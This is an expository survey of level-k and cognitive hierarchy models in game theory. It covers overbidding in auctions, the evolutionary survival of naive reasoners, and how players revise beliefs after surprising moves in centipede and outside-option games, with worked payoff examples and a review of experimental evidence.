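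Their formulas for a second-price auction show the size of these errors. Suppose there are four bidders, whose estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere within 12 of the prize's true value. A bidder with an estimate of 100 bids 94 in equilibrium, 100 at level 1 and 92 at level 2. If all four are at level 1, the winner pays the second-highest estimate, which is on average 2.4 more than the prize is worth. The winner's average profit is 3.6 if all four bid the equilibrium amount, and 5.6 if all four are at level 2. The level-2 bidders therefore gain at the seller's expense, even though each is wrong about the other three.

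People also bid more than the equilibrium amount in many experiments where each bidder knows what the prize is worth to her. Level-k beliefs explain less of the overbidding in these auctions. In a second-price auction, bidding one's true value is best whatever the others do, so a bidder loses nothing by holding false beliefs about them. In a first-price auction where all values in a range are equally likely, as in most experiments, level-1 and level-2 bidders make the equilibrium bid. Their beliefs lead them to bid differently only when values follow some other distribution.

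Crawford and Iriberri fitted their model to the first five rounds of bidding by 142 inexperienced subjects in four sets of experiments. The model allowed for two kinds of level-0 bidder, one who bids at random and one who bids her own estimate, and for some subjects who play the equilibrium. In three of the four data sets, between 59 and 65 percent of subjects fitted level 1 with a random level 0, and only 4 to 16 percent fitted the equilibrium. In the fourth, a second-price auction, 21 percent fitted that kind of level 1. Many subjects in that auction bid more than their own estimates, which the model can explain only as the response of level-2 bidders to overcautious rivals. Crawford and Iriberri suspect that these subjects did not understand the risk of bidding high when someone else's bid sets the price.

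The main rival theory was cursed equilibrium, in which bidders predict the distribution of bids correctly but partly or wholly ignore the link between rivals' bids and their information. Cursed equilibrium includes ordinary equilibrium as a special case. The level-k model fitted better in two of the three data sets with a common value, and cursed equilibrium fitted modestly better in the third. In the fourth data set, where bidders knew their own values, the level-k model fitted better than both ordinary equilibrium and a version of equilibrium with random errors.

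A level-k model can fit the bids well even if false beliefs about rivals don't cause the overbidding. In a second-price auction, a level-1 bidder and a fully cursed bidder make the same bid. Crawford and Iriberri discuss an experiment by Gary Charness and Dan Levin, who gave people the calculation behind the winner's curse as a problem with no opponents. The curse persisted, so at least part of it seems to come from difficulty with the calculation.

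Rasooly (2022), in *Going... going... wrong*, objects that the data set with known values could hardly distinguish level-k bidding from equilibrium, and he designed auctions that could. In one, every bidder pays her bid whether she wins or not. Suppose there are two bidders, and values and bids are whole numbers from 0 to 100. A level-1 bidder thinks her rival bids at random, so she expects raising her bid by 1 to add only 1/101 to her chance of winning. Even for a prize worth 100, that gain is worth less than the 1 it costs, so she bids 0. A level-2 bidder then usually bids 1 and a level-3 bidder 2. In equilibrium, a bidder with the highest possible value bids about half of it.

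Rasooly's subjects bid far more than levels 1 to 3 predict, and the equilibrium prediction was much closer to their bids. Without a limit on levels, the model typically put subjects at levels 30 to 35, which he regards as close to absurd. These estimates were almost unrelated to the same people's levels in a simpler game known to trigger level-k reasoning, and few subjects mentioned their rivals' reasoning when he asked them to explain their bids. Allowing for cognitive hierarchy beliefs did not change his conclusions. These results are strong evidence against level-k as a general theory of bidding, but his auctions had no common value, so they do not directly test the level-k explanation of the winner's curse.

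### Would naive players survive selection?

If false beliefs cost money, one might expect players who hold them to disappear over time. *Evolution of Smart-n Players* (Stahl, 1991), later published in a journal as *Evolution of Smartn Players* (Stahl, 1993), examines a related question. In the 1991 version, a large population plays one two-player game repeatedly, and types of player that earn more grow faster. "Dumb" players always choose the same action. Players at smartness level n know how many players are at each lower level and what those players do, and they choose among the actions that n rounds of reasoning leave open.

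Suppose only one action survives repeated elimination. Dumb players who always choose any other action die out, but those born to choose the surviving one do as well as the cleverest reasoners. In Stahl's words, "being right is just as good as being smart". More generally, if the mix of actions in the population settles down, every level keeps a share. If reasoning lowers a player's payoff by an amount that rises without limit as the level rises, the smartest types die out.

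These results concern limited reasoning more than naivety. Stahl's players give the right weight to people at their own level and above, and regard those people's choices as uncertain, rather than assuming that everyone else is below them. Each type also has unlimited time to adapt to a single game, whereas level-k models are about unfamiliar games.

Mohlin instead let players from different levels of the cognitive hierarchy compete while keeping their false beliefs. If players only need to coordinate on the same action, everyone above level 0 makes the same choice and earns the same, so selection removes only the level-0 players, who choose at random. If each player gains by being slightly more cunning than the other, only the highest levels survive.

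In a third kind of game, the best action is the one the opponent does not choose. The standard example is Hawk–Dove, in which two rivals each fight or give way. Suppose a Hawk earns 2 against a Dove and −2 against another Hawk, while a Dove earns 1 against a Dove and 0 against a Hawk. A level-1 player expects random choices and plays Dove, and a level-2 player expects only Doves and plays Hawk. No single level can make up the whole population for long, because everyone would make the same choice and the opposite choice would earn more. The population ends up with one third playing Hawk, for instance with two thirds at level 1 and one third at level 2. Every level-1 player is then wrong about everyone, since nobody chooses at random. But Hawk and Dove both earn an average of 2/3, so her mistake does not lower her payoff.

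In another of Mohlin's games, players keep making the mistake even though it lowers their payoffs. The table shows one player's payoff from each action, and the other player's payoffs follow the same rule.

| Her action | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **B** | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Only C survives repeated elimination, but B is the best response to someone who chooses at random. Suppose 15 of every 19 people choose at random and the other four are level-2 players. Each level-2 player believes that everyone else chooses at random, so she plays B. When two level-2 players meet, both get 0. Level-2 players earn 40/19 on average, or about 2.1, exactly as much as the random players. If their share grew, they would meet each other more often and earn less, so the population would return to the same mix. A level-2 player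 who realised that others were reasoning as she does would play C and earn about 2.5.

The journal version, *Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin, 2012), starts from the classic model and again finds that lower and higher levels coexist under plausible conditions. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a Theory of Mind*, found a similar result for the centipede game, in which two players take turns either ending the game or passing, which lets the stakes grow. Limited reasoners flourished, provided that they sometimes made reasoning mistakes and that later rounds offered tempting gains.

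The case for naivety is weaker if the population includes a player who knows the true mix of choices and best responds to it, a type Mohlin considers as an extension. No other type can earn more, so naive players can coexist with this one in a stable population only if their false beliefs lead them to choices that are also best against the true mix. This happens in Hawk–Dove, where both actions give the same payoff once the population has settled. It does not happen in the game with A, B and C, where the informed player would choose C, earn more than everyone else and spread.

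## What does a level-k player conclude from a move she thought impossible?

A classic level-k player is certain that her opponent is at level k−1. If he makes a move that no level k−1 player would make, Bayes' rule does not determine her new belief, because she gave that move probability zero.

Lin and Palfrey (2024) call this a "logical conundrum" in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*. They say it arises because a player in the classic model starts out believing that her opponents all reason at a single level, and she ignores what has happened earlier in the game. Their remedy is to have her start out assigning some probability to every lower level.

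A surprised player still has to choose her next move, so economists who keep the classic belief need a rule for what she thinks at that point. Under *backward level-k*, she still expects level k−1 play, whereas under *strong level-k* she lowers her estimate of the opponent to the highest level that could have made the surprising move.

### Expecting level k−1 from here on

A player who follows backward level-k ignores how the game reached the current point and considers only what a level k−1 opponent would do from there on. The rule requires a complete plan for every level, including choices for situations that the plan itself would prevent, so a surprised player always has a prediction of what comes next. To build these plans, the analyst assumes that level-1 players expect random choices at every information set and works out their best choice at each one. Level-2 players then respond,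 at each information set, to the rest of the level-1 plan, and higher levels follow the same pattern.

Researchers have applied the rule mainly to the centipede game. (Teck-Hua Ho and Xuanming Su used it within each game and let players revise their beliefs only between games.) The table gives the dollar payoffs for a four-move version from a 1992 experiment by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey. Ann moves first, and whoever takes ends the game.

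| How the game ends | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Ben takes at move 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Ben takes at move 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Nobody takes | 6.40 | 1.60 |

Standard theory solves the game from the end. Ben would take at move 4, since $3.20 is more than $1.60. Ann would therefore take at move 3, Ben at move 2 and Ann at move 1, so the two would get 50 cents in total.

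Level-k players get further. At move 3, a level-1 Ann expects Ben to take or pass with equal chance, so passing is worth 3.60 to her on average and taking only 1.60. The same calculation makes her pass at move 1. The other plans follow in the same way:

| Level | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | always passes | passes, then takes at move 4 |
| 2 | passes, then takes at move 3 | passes, then takes at move 4 |
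| 3 | passes, then takes at move 3 | takes at move 2 |
| 4 and above | takes at move 1 | takes at move 2 |

A level-5 Ben expects a level-4 Ann to take immediately. If she passes, then under backward level-k he does not revise his belief that she is at level 4. He expects her to take at move 3, so he takes 0.80 at move 2. But Ann would have passed only if she were at level 3 or below. If she is at level 1, she will pass again and he can get 3.20 by waiting. If she is at level 2 or 3, waiting leaves him with 0.40. He should therefore wait if he thinks the chance that she is at level 1 is above one in seven.

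The rule is sensible if Ann passed by mistake. If she meant to take at move 1 but pressed the wrong button, she will probably take at move 3, as Ben expects. The rule is much less sensible if she passed on purpose, because her reason for passing may also affect what she does next.

### Levels in centipede experiments

Kawagoe and Takizawa (2010), in *Level-k Analysis of Experimental Centipede Games*, estimated how many people were at each level in the first round of McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment. They assumed nobody was at level 0 or above level 4. They allowed for errors, with an error less likely the more it reduces the player's payoff, so any move can happen in their model.

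| Version of the game | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four moves | 47.5% | 22.6% | 29.9% | 0% |
| Six moves | 7.4% | 30.8% | 46.8% | 15.0% |

(Their list of predictions for the four-move game has a level-2 Ben taking at move 2, although his best reply to an Ann who always passes is to wait for the 3.20 at move 4. The estimates agree with waiting. With the listed predictions, about 30 percent of first movers would have taken at move 1, whereas nobody did and the fitted model has nobody doing so.)

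The four-move estimates reproduce the data almost perfectly, largely because the model has as many adjustable numbers as the data have independent percentages. The game can end in five ways, so four of the percentages are independent, and the model's four adjustable numbers are three shares and an error rate. The reported percentages correspond to only 29 games. In the version with two more moves, the estimated share at level 1 drops from almost half to 7 percent. Unless the two groups of subjects were very different, the estimates do not measure a trait that stays fixed from game to game.

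They also don't test how backward level-k treats surprises. Ben can be surprised while following his own plan only if he is at level 5 or above in the four-move game, or at level 7 in the six-move game. Kawagoe and Takizawa's own experiment has the same limitation. They had subjects in Japan first commit to a complete plan for a six-move game and then play it move by move, without learning the result in between. The games ended at similar points both ways, but this is weak evidence that unexpected moves did not change people's minds, because the model predicts hardly any unexpected moves at the levels people seem to reach.

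Kawagoe and Takizawa mainly wanted to know why people pass at all. Ann will pass if she believes that Ben is generous and always passes, but also if she believes that he chooses at random. The journal version, *Level-k analysis of experimental centipede games* (2012), reports that when the total sum grows, level-k models generally fit better than the main alternative, quantal response equilibrium, in which people make errors and correctly allow for the errors of others. When the total stays constant, a version of quantal response that includes some altruists fits better.

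*Non-equilibrium play in centipede games* (García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík, 2020) concludes that no single model explains why people depart from equilibrium, since level-k and quantal response each account for different subjects. The usual centipede games do not separate the competing explanations well, so the experiment used 16 six-move games, including some in which the total payoff shrinks or goes up and down (described in Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016, a discussion-paper version). In most of the 16 games, only about 10 percent of first movers ended the game on their first move. Preferences such as altruism explained very little.

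This is better evidence for level-k reasoning than a fit to one or two games, because each subject left a pattern of choices across 16 games. But the subjects chose complete plans and received no feedback until the end, so none of them faced an unexpected move, and the design cannot show what a surprised player thinks. Iriberri and colleagues had good reasons for this design. Live play reveals the whole plan of a player who takes at move 1 but only part of the plan of an opponent who was waiting, and results from one game would have influenced choices in the next.

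### Giving the opponent as much credit as possible

Schipper and Zhou developed strong level-k so that players could learn from moves within a game. The definition works as follows.

1. The analyst fixes what level-1 players believe at each information set, usually that all the opponents' strategies are equally likely.
2. Level-1 players choose a strategy that is a best response to this belief at every information set the strategy allows them to reach.
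3. A level-k player who reaches an information set checks whether opponents at level k−1 could have brought the game there. If they could, she is certain that they are at level k−1.
4. If they could not, she tries level k−2, then k−3 and so on down to level 1. She becomes certain of the first level that fits.
5. If no level fits, she returns to the level-1 belief and treats her opponents as level 0.

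A level-k player best responds to her current belief at each information set. She updates that belief by Bayes' rule as long as she sees no move she thought impossible.

The search from the top down follows the *best-rationalization principle*, which the game theorist Pierpaolo Battigalli proposed in 1996. Under it, a player credits her opponent with the highest degree of rationality that fits the moves she has seen. Schipper and Zhou argue that someone who dismisses every odd move as a mistake learns little from her opponent's play. A strong level-k player first tries to make sense of such a move, though only "within her own (limited) thinking".

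A level-k player starts by assuming that her opponent reasons at level k−1, the highest level she considers possible, and lowers that estimate each time he makes a move she can't explain. Under this rule, if he reasons further than she does and makes such a move, she concludes that he reasons less than she had thought.

In games with three or more players, the definition uses one level that fits all the opponents together, so an odd move by Carol also lowers the level of reasoning Ann expects of Ben, even if Ben has done nothing unusual. This does not arise in Schipper and Zhou's examples, which all have two players.

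Lin and Palfrey describe strong level-k as a non-Bayesian approach. A surprised player drops the hypothesis she was certain of and becomes equally certain of the next one, without ever weighing one level against another. A Bayesian would do almost the same if she gave level k−1 nearly all the probability, level k−2 nearly all of what remained, and so on. Such extreme weights are hard to justify as a description of any real group of people.

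In the four-move centipede game, strong and backward level-k lead to the same result. When Ann passes, a level-5 Ben who follows strong level-k rules out level 4 and concludes that she is at level 3. A level-3 Ann would take at move 3, so he takes at move 2, as before. His belief now fits what he has seen, but he still ignores the possibility that she is at level 1. If she is, overestimating her level costs him 2.40.

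### When entering looks like noise

The two rules lead to different choices in the battle of the sexes with an outside option. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to choose the same action, but each prefers a different one. Here Ann first decides whether to play at all. If she stays out, she receives a fixed payoff and the game ends. If she enters, she and Ben each choose B or S without seeing the other's choice. The following payoffs, with Ann's first, lead to the predictions in Schipper and Zhou's example:

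| | Ben: B | Ben: S |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: B** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: S** | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |

Suppose Ann gets 3 if she stays out. A level-1 Ann expects Ben to choose at random, so entering and choosing B is worth only 2.5 to her, and she stays out. If a level-1 Ben gets to move, he also expects Ann to choose at random. S is worth 2.5 to him and B only 0.5, so he chooses S. A level-2 Ann expects Ben to choose S, so she stays out too.

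A level-2 Ben is certain that Ann is at level 1 and will stay out. If she enters, only level 0 is left to explain the move, so he treats her as level 0 and chooses S. A level-3 Ben tries level 2 and then level 1, but neither would have entered, so he also falls back on level 0. The same happens at every higher level, with Ben always taking Ann's entry for a random move.

This is a poor reading of Ann's move, because she gave up a certain 3 and could earn at most 1 by choosing S. If her move had any purpose, she must be planning to choose B in the hope of earning 5. Ben could earn 1 by choosing B too, but he chooses S and both get nothing.

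This mistake comes from the assumption that level-0 players choose at random, not from the ceiling on Ben's beliefs. Entering is rational for Ann if she thinks Ben will choose B with a probability above 60 percent, but under that assumption she doesn't think so at any level. She therefore stays out at every level, so even if Ben allowed for opponents at his own level or above, he would find none who would enter.

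### A small change in the payoff

Now suppose staying out gives Ann only 2. A level-1 Ann still expects 2.5 from entering, so this time she enters and chooses B. A level-2 Ann expects a level-1 Ben, who would treat her entry as random and choose S, so she stays out. A level-2 Ben expects a level-1 Ann and correctly responds to her entry with B.

If Ben is at level 3, he expects Ann to be at level 2 and stay out. When she enters, he rules out level 2 and finds that level 1 is consistent with her move. He infers that she will choose B, so he chooses B too. This is forward induction, in which a player infers what an opponent will do next from the purpose of her earlier move.

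Ben can make the right choice while being wrong about Ann. If Ann is also at level 3, she enters because she expects a level-2 Ben to choose B. Ben concludes that she is at level 1 and that she expects him to choose at random. He has underestimated her by two levels, but B is his best response either way, and they earn 5 and 1.

The table compares the two rules. Each cell gives Ann's choice and then what Ben does if she enters.

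| Level | Strong, Out pays 3 | Strong, Out pays 2 | Backward, Out pays 3 | Backward, Out pays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Out; S | Enter with B; S | Out; S | Enter with B; S |
| 2 | Out; S | Out; B | Out; B | Out; B |
| 3 | Out; S | Enter with B; B | Enter with B; S | Enter with B; S |
| 4 | Out; S | Enter with B; B | Out; B | Out; B |

Under backward level-k, the choices go on alternating above level 4. A level-2 Ben chooses B even when staying out pays 3, because a level-1 Ann would choose B if she ever entered and he ignores the fact that she would not enter. This looks like forward induction, but he infers nothing from her move. (Schipper and Zhou's list for a payoff of 3 has Ben choosing B from level 2 upward. It has a level-2 Ann planning B although she expects Ben to choose S. With a payoff of 2, where the game after entry is identical, they have her planning S, which is her better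 reply and leads to the alternation shown here.)

The predictions of strong level-k change when the outside payoff passes 2.5, the value a level-1 Ann places on entering. Between 1 and 2.5 the predictions are the same as at 2, and between 2.5 and 5 they are the same as at 3. Below 1, Ann enters at every level, so entry never surprises Ben and the two rules make the same predictions. Both players then switch between B and S from one level to the next.

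Such a sharp change is awkward for experimenters, who control how much money people receive but not how much they value it. If staying out pays $2.40, a slightly cautious level-1 player may prefer that to an even chance of $5 or nothing. The model would then also predict different behaviour at every level above hers. Schipper and Zhou acknowledge that their model is very sensitive to such errors. They also point out that experiments can test a theory that makes different predictions on either side of 2.5.

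### Reasoning without a fixed level 0

A surprised player can also look for a purpose behind a move without assuming anything about level 0. The economist David Pearce introduced such a theory in 1984, now known as strong rationalizability, which extends rationalizability to games with several moves. At each step of elimination, a player keeps believing that her opponent's strategy has survived the previous rounds, as long as some surviving strategy fits what she has seen.

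In Ann and Ben's game, entering and then choosing S can earn Ann at most 1, so she will not do it if she could get 2 or 3 by staying out. If she enters, Ben therefore knows that she will choose B, and he chooses B too. Ann foresees this and enters, because 5 is more than she gets outside. The argument holds for any outside payoff between 1 and 5, so its prediction does not change at 2.5.

At an outside payoff of 3, strong rationalizability and strong level-k thus make opposite predictions about Ann. By the third step of elimination, she enters and both players choose B, whereas a level-3 Ann stays out. Fixing level 0 can therefore produce choices that rationalizability rules out when a game has several moves. This cannot happen in a game where everyone chooses at once. Schipper and Zhou prove that any level-k choice in such a game also survives k rounds of elimination, so fixing level 0 only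 narrows down what rationalizability allows.

Schipper and Zhou show that adding random level-0 beliefs to strong rationalizability can produce a contradiction if players must hold those beliefs at every step. When the outside payoff is below 1, Ben concludes at the second step that Ann will choose B. He would then have to be certain of B while also thinking B and S equally likely, so no strategy is left. Strong level-k avoids the contradiction by requiring the random belief only at level 1 and keeping it as a fallback at higher levels. They expect that in some games this will make the resulting choices hard to justify by players' beliefs about one another's rationality.

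### Plans made in advance

Many studies avoid the surprise problem by applying level-k to the normal form, a table in which each player chooses a complete plan before the game starts. But this leaves some choices unpredicted. When the outside payoff is 3, a level-2 Ben expects Ann to stay out, so B and S are equally good plans for him and the model allows both. A level-3 Ann may then expect B and enter, or expect S and stay out. From level 3 on, the normal form allows nearly every sensible outcome.

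Strong level-k is more precise because Ben's plan must also be a best response if Ann does enter. Schipper and Zhou prove more generally that if level-1 players give every opponent strategy positive probability, then at each level normal-form level-k allows every outcome that strong level-k allows. In some games, strong level-k allows fewer. At level 1, normal-form, strong and backward level-k all allow the same outcomes, because level-1 players expect random choices and no move can surprise them.

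The theorem is about precision, and a more precise prediction can still be wrong. When the outside payoff is 3, the normal form allows Ann to enter and Ben to understand why, but strong level-k excludes this outcome.

### Three experiments revisited

Schipper and Zhou compared these predictions with data from three earlier experiments on games of this type. They present the comparison as a proof of concept and do not claim that strong level-k predicts behaviour better than its rivals. They suggest comparing theories that differ in only one respect to see whether that difference matters.

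The table shows how people behaved, as far as we can infer it from the reported percentages. An entry is "purposeful" if the entrant then took the only action that could have made entering worthwhile. The last column gives the share of second movers who chose the best reply to a purposeful entry.

| Experiment | First mover stays out | Purposeful entry | Other entry | Second mover replies as if entry were purposeful |
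|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, 1993 | 20% | 78% | 2% | 92% |
| Balkenborg and Nagel, 2016 | 88% | 2% | 10% | 57% |
| Evdokimov and Rustichini, 2016 | 62% | 36% | 2% | 78% |

In the 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, strong level-k and the normal-form model make the same prediction for second movers at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. In the normal-form model, a level-3 second mover expects the first mover to stay out, so the model allows either action and trivially fits 100 percent of choices. Strong level-k allows only the reply to a purposeful entry, which accounts for 92 percent of choices. Schipper and Zhou infer that only 8 percent of second movers were unable to do forward induction.

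The 92 percent cannot support that conclusion. Level 2 predicts the same action in both versions of the model, and so does strong rationalizability, so the choice does not show that a subject is a level-3 player who has just revised her belief. The data also come from the last 11 of 22 rounds. By then, subjects had played in both roles, and about 39 out of 40 entries were purposeful. A subject who had noticed what people usually do after entering would have made the same choice without thinking about why they entered.

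The prediction is also sensitive to small changes in risk attitude. In this game, a level-1 first mover is indifferent between entering and staying out. If level-1 players were even slightly averse to risk, they would stay out. Second movers at every level would then interpret entry as a random move, and strong level-k would predict the action that only 8 percent chose.

In Dieter Balkenborg and Rosemarie Nagel's experiment, 154 students kept the same role for 50 rounds with changing partners. Staying out paid the first mover 7. Strong level-k predicts that she stays out at every level, which fits 88 percent of first movers' choices. It also predicts that the second mover treats any entry as random, which fits only 43 percent of second movers' choices. Strong rationalizability predicts a purposeful entry, which fits 2 percent of first movers' choices, but the reply it predicts fits 57 percent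 of second movers' choices.

Most of these second movers overestimated the entrants' reasoning. About four in five entrants went on to choose the action that could lead to an equal split of 6 each, less than the 7 they had given up. The best reply was therefore the one strong level-k predicts, although the entrants were not choosing at random. Some entrants may have cared about fairness, which none of these models includes.

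The third experiment, by Piotr Evdokimov and Aldo Rustichini, used a similar game with 230 participants. Strong level-k again predicts that first movers stay out, and 62 percent did. But nearly all entries were purposeful, and 78 percent of second movers replied accordingly. A second mover who treated entry as noise would usually have ended up with a mismatch. Together, the two experiments suggest that neither reading of an unexpected entry is right in general, because the right reading depends on who enters and why.

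In both of the 2016 experiments, random level-0 beliefs fit first movers better than second movers. Schipper and Zhou speculate that people naturally expect random play when they know nothing about an opponent, but less so when they have just watched him move. This is plausible, though first movers may have had other reasons to stay out. In Balkenborg and Nagel's game, the equal split is an obvious focal point, and a first mover who expects it earns more by taking the 7, even if she doesn't believe anyone plays at random.

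Choices alone cannot show how a second mover interprets the first mover's pass, so Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, asked people directly. The experiment used three-move centipede games with 120 students in Pittsburgh. Equilibrium required the first mover to end the game at once, but passing was rational for anyone who thought the second mover was more than one-third likely to pass too. Second movers estimated the probabilities of various combinations of the first mover's plan and the first mover's forecast of the second mover's choice. If the first mover passed, they estimated these probabilities again.

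After an unexpected pass, second movers were seldom certain both that the first mover was responding rationally to her own forecast and that she believed them to be rational. A pass can be consistent with both, so this is some evidence against the best-rationalization principle as a description of what people do. But certainty is a strict standard, and a second mover can lose some confidence in her opponent's rationality without concluding that the opponent is choosing at random.

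## How do beliefs change during play if several lower levels seemed possible from the start?

A player who thinks from the start that her opponent could be at any of several lower levels can apply Bayes' rule after every move, so she needs no special rule for surprises. Lin and Palfrey used this idea in the *dynamic cognitive hierarchy*, a version of the cognitive hierarchy model for games with several moves. However much its players learn about their opponents, they can never conclude that an opponent reasons as far as they do.

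### How the model works

A level-k player starts with the cognitive hierarchy belief gₖ. Write m for the moves her opponent has made so far and Pₕ(m) for the probability that a level-h opponent would have made them. Her updated belief is

gₖ(h | m) = gₖ(h) × Pₕ(m) / [gₖ(0) × P₀(m) + … + gₖ(k−1) × Pₖ₋₁(m)]

Level-0 players choose each available action with equal probability at every information set. P₀(m) is therefore positive whatever the opponent does, so the denominator is never zero. If he makes a move that no player at level 1 or above would make, she concludes that he is at level 0.

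A level-k player initially assigns zero probability to her opponent being at level k or above, and Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero, so no sequence of moves can convince her that her opponent reasons above level k−1.

At each information set she chooses the action with the highest expected payoff under her current belief. She also looks ahead, allowing for what she will learn later and for what her own moves will teach opponents at lower levels. (A chain store might fight an early competitor, for instance, so that later ones take it for a random player.)

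### A four-move centipede game

Lin and Palfrey analyse centipede games in which each pass raises both payoffs by a fixed amount c, and whoever takes gets 1 more than the other player. They assume c is between 1/3 and 1, because below that range every strategic player takes at once and above it everyone always passes. With c = 0.5 and four moves, the payoffs are as follows.

| How the game ends | Ann | Ben |
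|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben takes at move 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben takes at move 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Nobody takes | 3 | 2 |

Suppose levels follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.5. A level-1 Ann expects Ben to move at random, so at move 3 she values passing at 2.25 and taking at 2, and she passes. She also passes at move 1. A level-1 Ben passes at move 2 and takes at move 4.

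A level-2 Ann starts out thinking that Ben is at level 0 with probability 0.40 and at level 1 with probability 0.60. She passes at move 1. If Ben then passes at move 2, her probability that he is at level 0 falls to (0.40 × 0.5) / (0.40 × 0.5 + 0.60) = 0.25, because a level-0 Ben passes there half the time and a level-1 Ben always does. Only a level-0 Ben might pass again at move 4, and he does so half the time, so the chance of another pass is 0.125. Her expected payoff from passing at move 3 is therefore 0.125 × 3 + 0.875 × 1.5, or about 1.69. Taking gives her 2, so she takes.

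She would have taken at move 3 even with her original belief, under which passing is worth 1.80. Updating on Ben's pass changes her choice only if c is between 2/3 and 7/9. At c = 0.75, for example, taking pays 2.50, while passing is worth 2.60 under her original belief and 2.47 after the update.

With c = 0.5, no strategic player takes at move 1 or 2, however high her level. Ben would take at move 2 only if he thought Ann had less than a one-in-three chance of passing at move 3. Even a very sophisticated Ben puts that chance at about 44 percent, because he remembers how many people are at levels 0 and 1. In the classic model, by contrast, a level-4 Ann would take at move 1.

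### Learning under a false assumption

Lin and Palfrey point out that level-k players have what economists call a misspecified model, one that gives no weight to the truth. A player with such a model can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still end up believing whichever of her wrong hypotheses fits best.

In the centipede game, the mistake does not reduce the level-2 Ann's payoff. She thinks no Ben is at level 2 or above, but about half of the Bens who pass at move 2 are. They take at move 4, just as a level-1 Ben does, so she still predicts their move correctly.

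It does cost something in another of Lin and Palfrey's examples:

```
Ann
├─ Left ─── Ben ─┬─ Stop ........................... 3, 4
│                └─ Pass ── Ann ─┬─ Up ............. 1, 6
│                                └─ Down ........... 4, 3
└─ Right ── Ben ─┬─ Stop ........................... 2, 5
                 └─ Pass ── Ann ─┬─ Stop ........... 6, 1
                                 └─ Pass ── Ben ─┬─ Up .... 10, 2

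└─ Down ..  3, 3
```

A level-1 Ann goes Right, attracted by the chance of 10. A level-2 Ann realises that Ben will probably stop there and leave her with 2, so she goes Left.

Suppose that Ann and Ben are both at level 2, and Ben initially thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Ann is a strategic player. Ann makes a strategic move by going Left. Ben reasons that a level-1 player would have gone Right, so he becomes certain that Ann is at level 0 and chooses randomly. He passes, because a random choice would give him 6 or 3 with equal chance, while stopping would give him only 4. Ann then chooses Down, and he gets 3.

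A level-3 Ben draws the opposite conclusion from the same move. He starts with probabilities of 28, 41 and 31 percent for levels 0, 1 and 2. A level-1 Ann would never go Left, and a level-0 Ann is less likely to do so than a level-2 Ann, so his probabilities become 31 percent for level 0 and 69 percent for level 2. Passing is now worth less than 3.5 to him, so he stops and gets 4. Ann's move lowers her expected level from 0.6 to 0 for a level-2 Ben, but raises it from 1.0 to 1.4 for a level-3 Ben.

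### What players can no longer learn

The set of levels a player considers possible can only shrink during a game, because once a move has reduced a level's probability to zero, no later move can raise it. No move can raise the ceiling for the same reason. If the move that ruled out a level was accidental, the player who saw it will misjudge her opponent until the game ends. Lin and Palfrey call this kind of learning "extreme" and suggest letting strategic players make occasional errors. Every lower level would then keep some probability, but a player would still rule out her own level and all higher ones.

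If everyone sees every move, players also learn about each opponent separately. An odd move by Carol does not change what Ann thinks of Ben, although it can under strong level-k. The separation can fail when some moves are hidden. Suppose a level-1 player in either of two opponents' roles would go right, and a player knows that one opponent went left and the other right, but not who went which way. She can infer that they are not both at level 1, so anything that makes her more confident that one is at level 1 makes her less confident that the other is.

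Some moves show everyone that a player is level 0. If Ann goes Right in the game above, Ben gets 5 by stopping and at most 3 by passing. Passing is strictly dominated, so if he passes, every strategic Ann concludes that he is choosing at random. Whatever her level, she then passes too, since an even chance of 10 or 3 is worth more than the 6 she could take. Under backward induction, she would take the 6, because a rational Ben would choose Down at his last move. Lin and Palfrey prove that play rarely reaches such points if few people are at level 0. In this game, at most 11 percent of Bens would pass.

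High-level players can also miss the backward-induction outcome when nobody has made a dominated move. In the game above, that outcome (the subgame-perfect outcome) is for Ann to go Left and Ben to stop, with payoffs of 3 and 4. It stays the same if Ann's payoff from Down after Left drops from 4 to 1.5. But a level-1 Ann still goes Right, and so does a level-2 Ann, who expects a level-1 Ben to pass after Left and leave her with 1.5. Ben, whatever his level, then interprets Left as a random move and passes, which gives Ann, whatever hers, a reason to avoid it. Any two strategic players end up with payoffs of 2 and 5.

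With an average level of 1.5, the subgame-perfect outcome occurs in about 1 percent of games, and only when both players choose it at random. It becomes even rarer as the share of level-0 players falls. Ann would get 3 if Ben understood that she had gone Left on purpose, but he never concludes this, however much either of them reasons.

### The dispute over forward induction

Schipper and Zhou expect the dynamic cognitive hierarchy to produce less forward induction than strong level-k does, and they do not consider this a defect. A strong level-k player assumes that an opponent who makes a surprising move is reasoning at as high a level as possible, whereas a Bayesian whose beliefs are spread over several lower levels always keeps some probability on random play.

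In their own example, the battle of the sexes with an outside option, the two models predict the same choices at every level if the payoffs are those used earlier and the average level is 1.5. This holds whether staying out pays Ann 2 or 3. When it pays 2, a random Ann enters half the time and a level-1 Ann always does, so after seeing her enter, a level-2 Ben thinks there is a 25 percent chance that she is random. He therefore puts the chance that she will choose B at 87.5 percent. He prefers B whenever that chance is above 83.3 percent, so he chooses B, as he does under strong level-k.

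Forward induction would disappear if there were enough random players to bring the average level below 1, because every strategic Ben would then choose S after Ann entered. Schipper and Zhou are therefore right that belief in random players can block forward induction, but whether it does depends on how common those players are. When staying out pays 3, no strategic Ann enters, so Ben has no purposeful entry to recognise in either model. Lin and Palfrey (2022) acknowledge in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Extensive Form Games*, an earlier version of their paper, that forward induction can fail even if the average level grows without limit.

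The two teams also disagree about what causes the surprise problem. Lin and Palfrey blame it partly on the classic player's certainty about her opponent's level. Schipper and Zhou reply that strong level-k keeps this certainty and still works in games with several moves, though it needs an extra rule.

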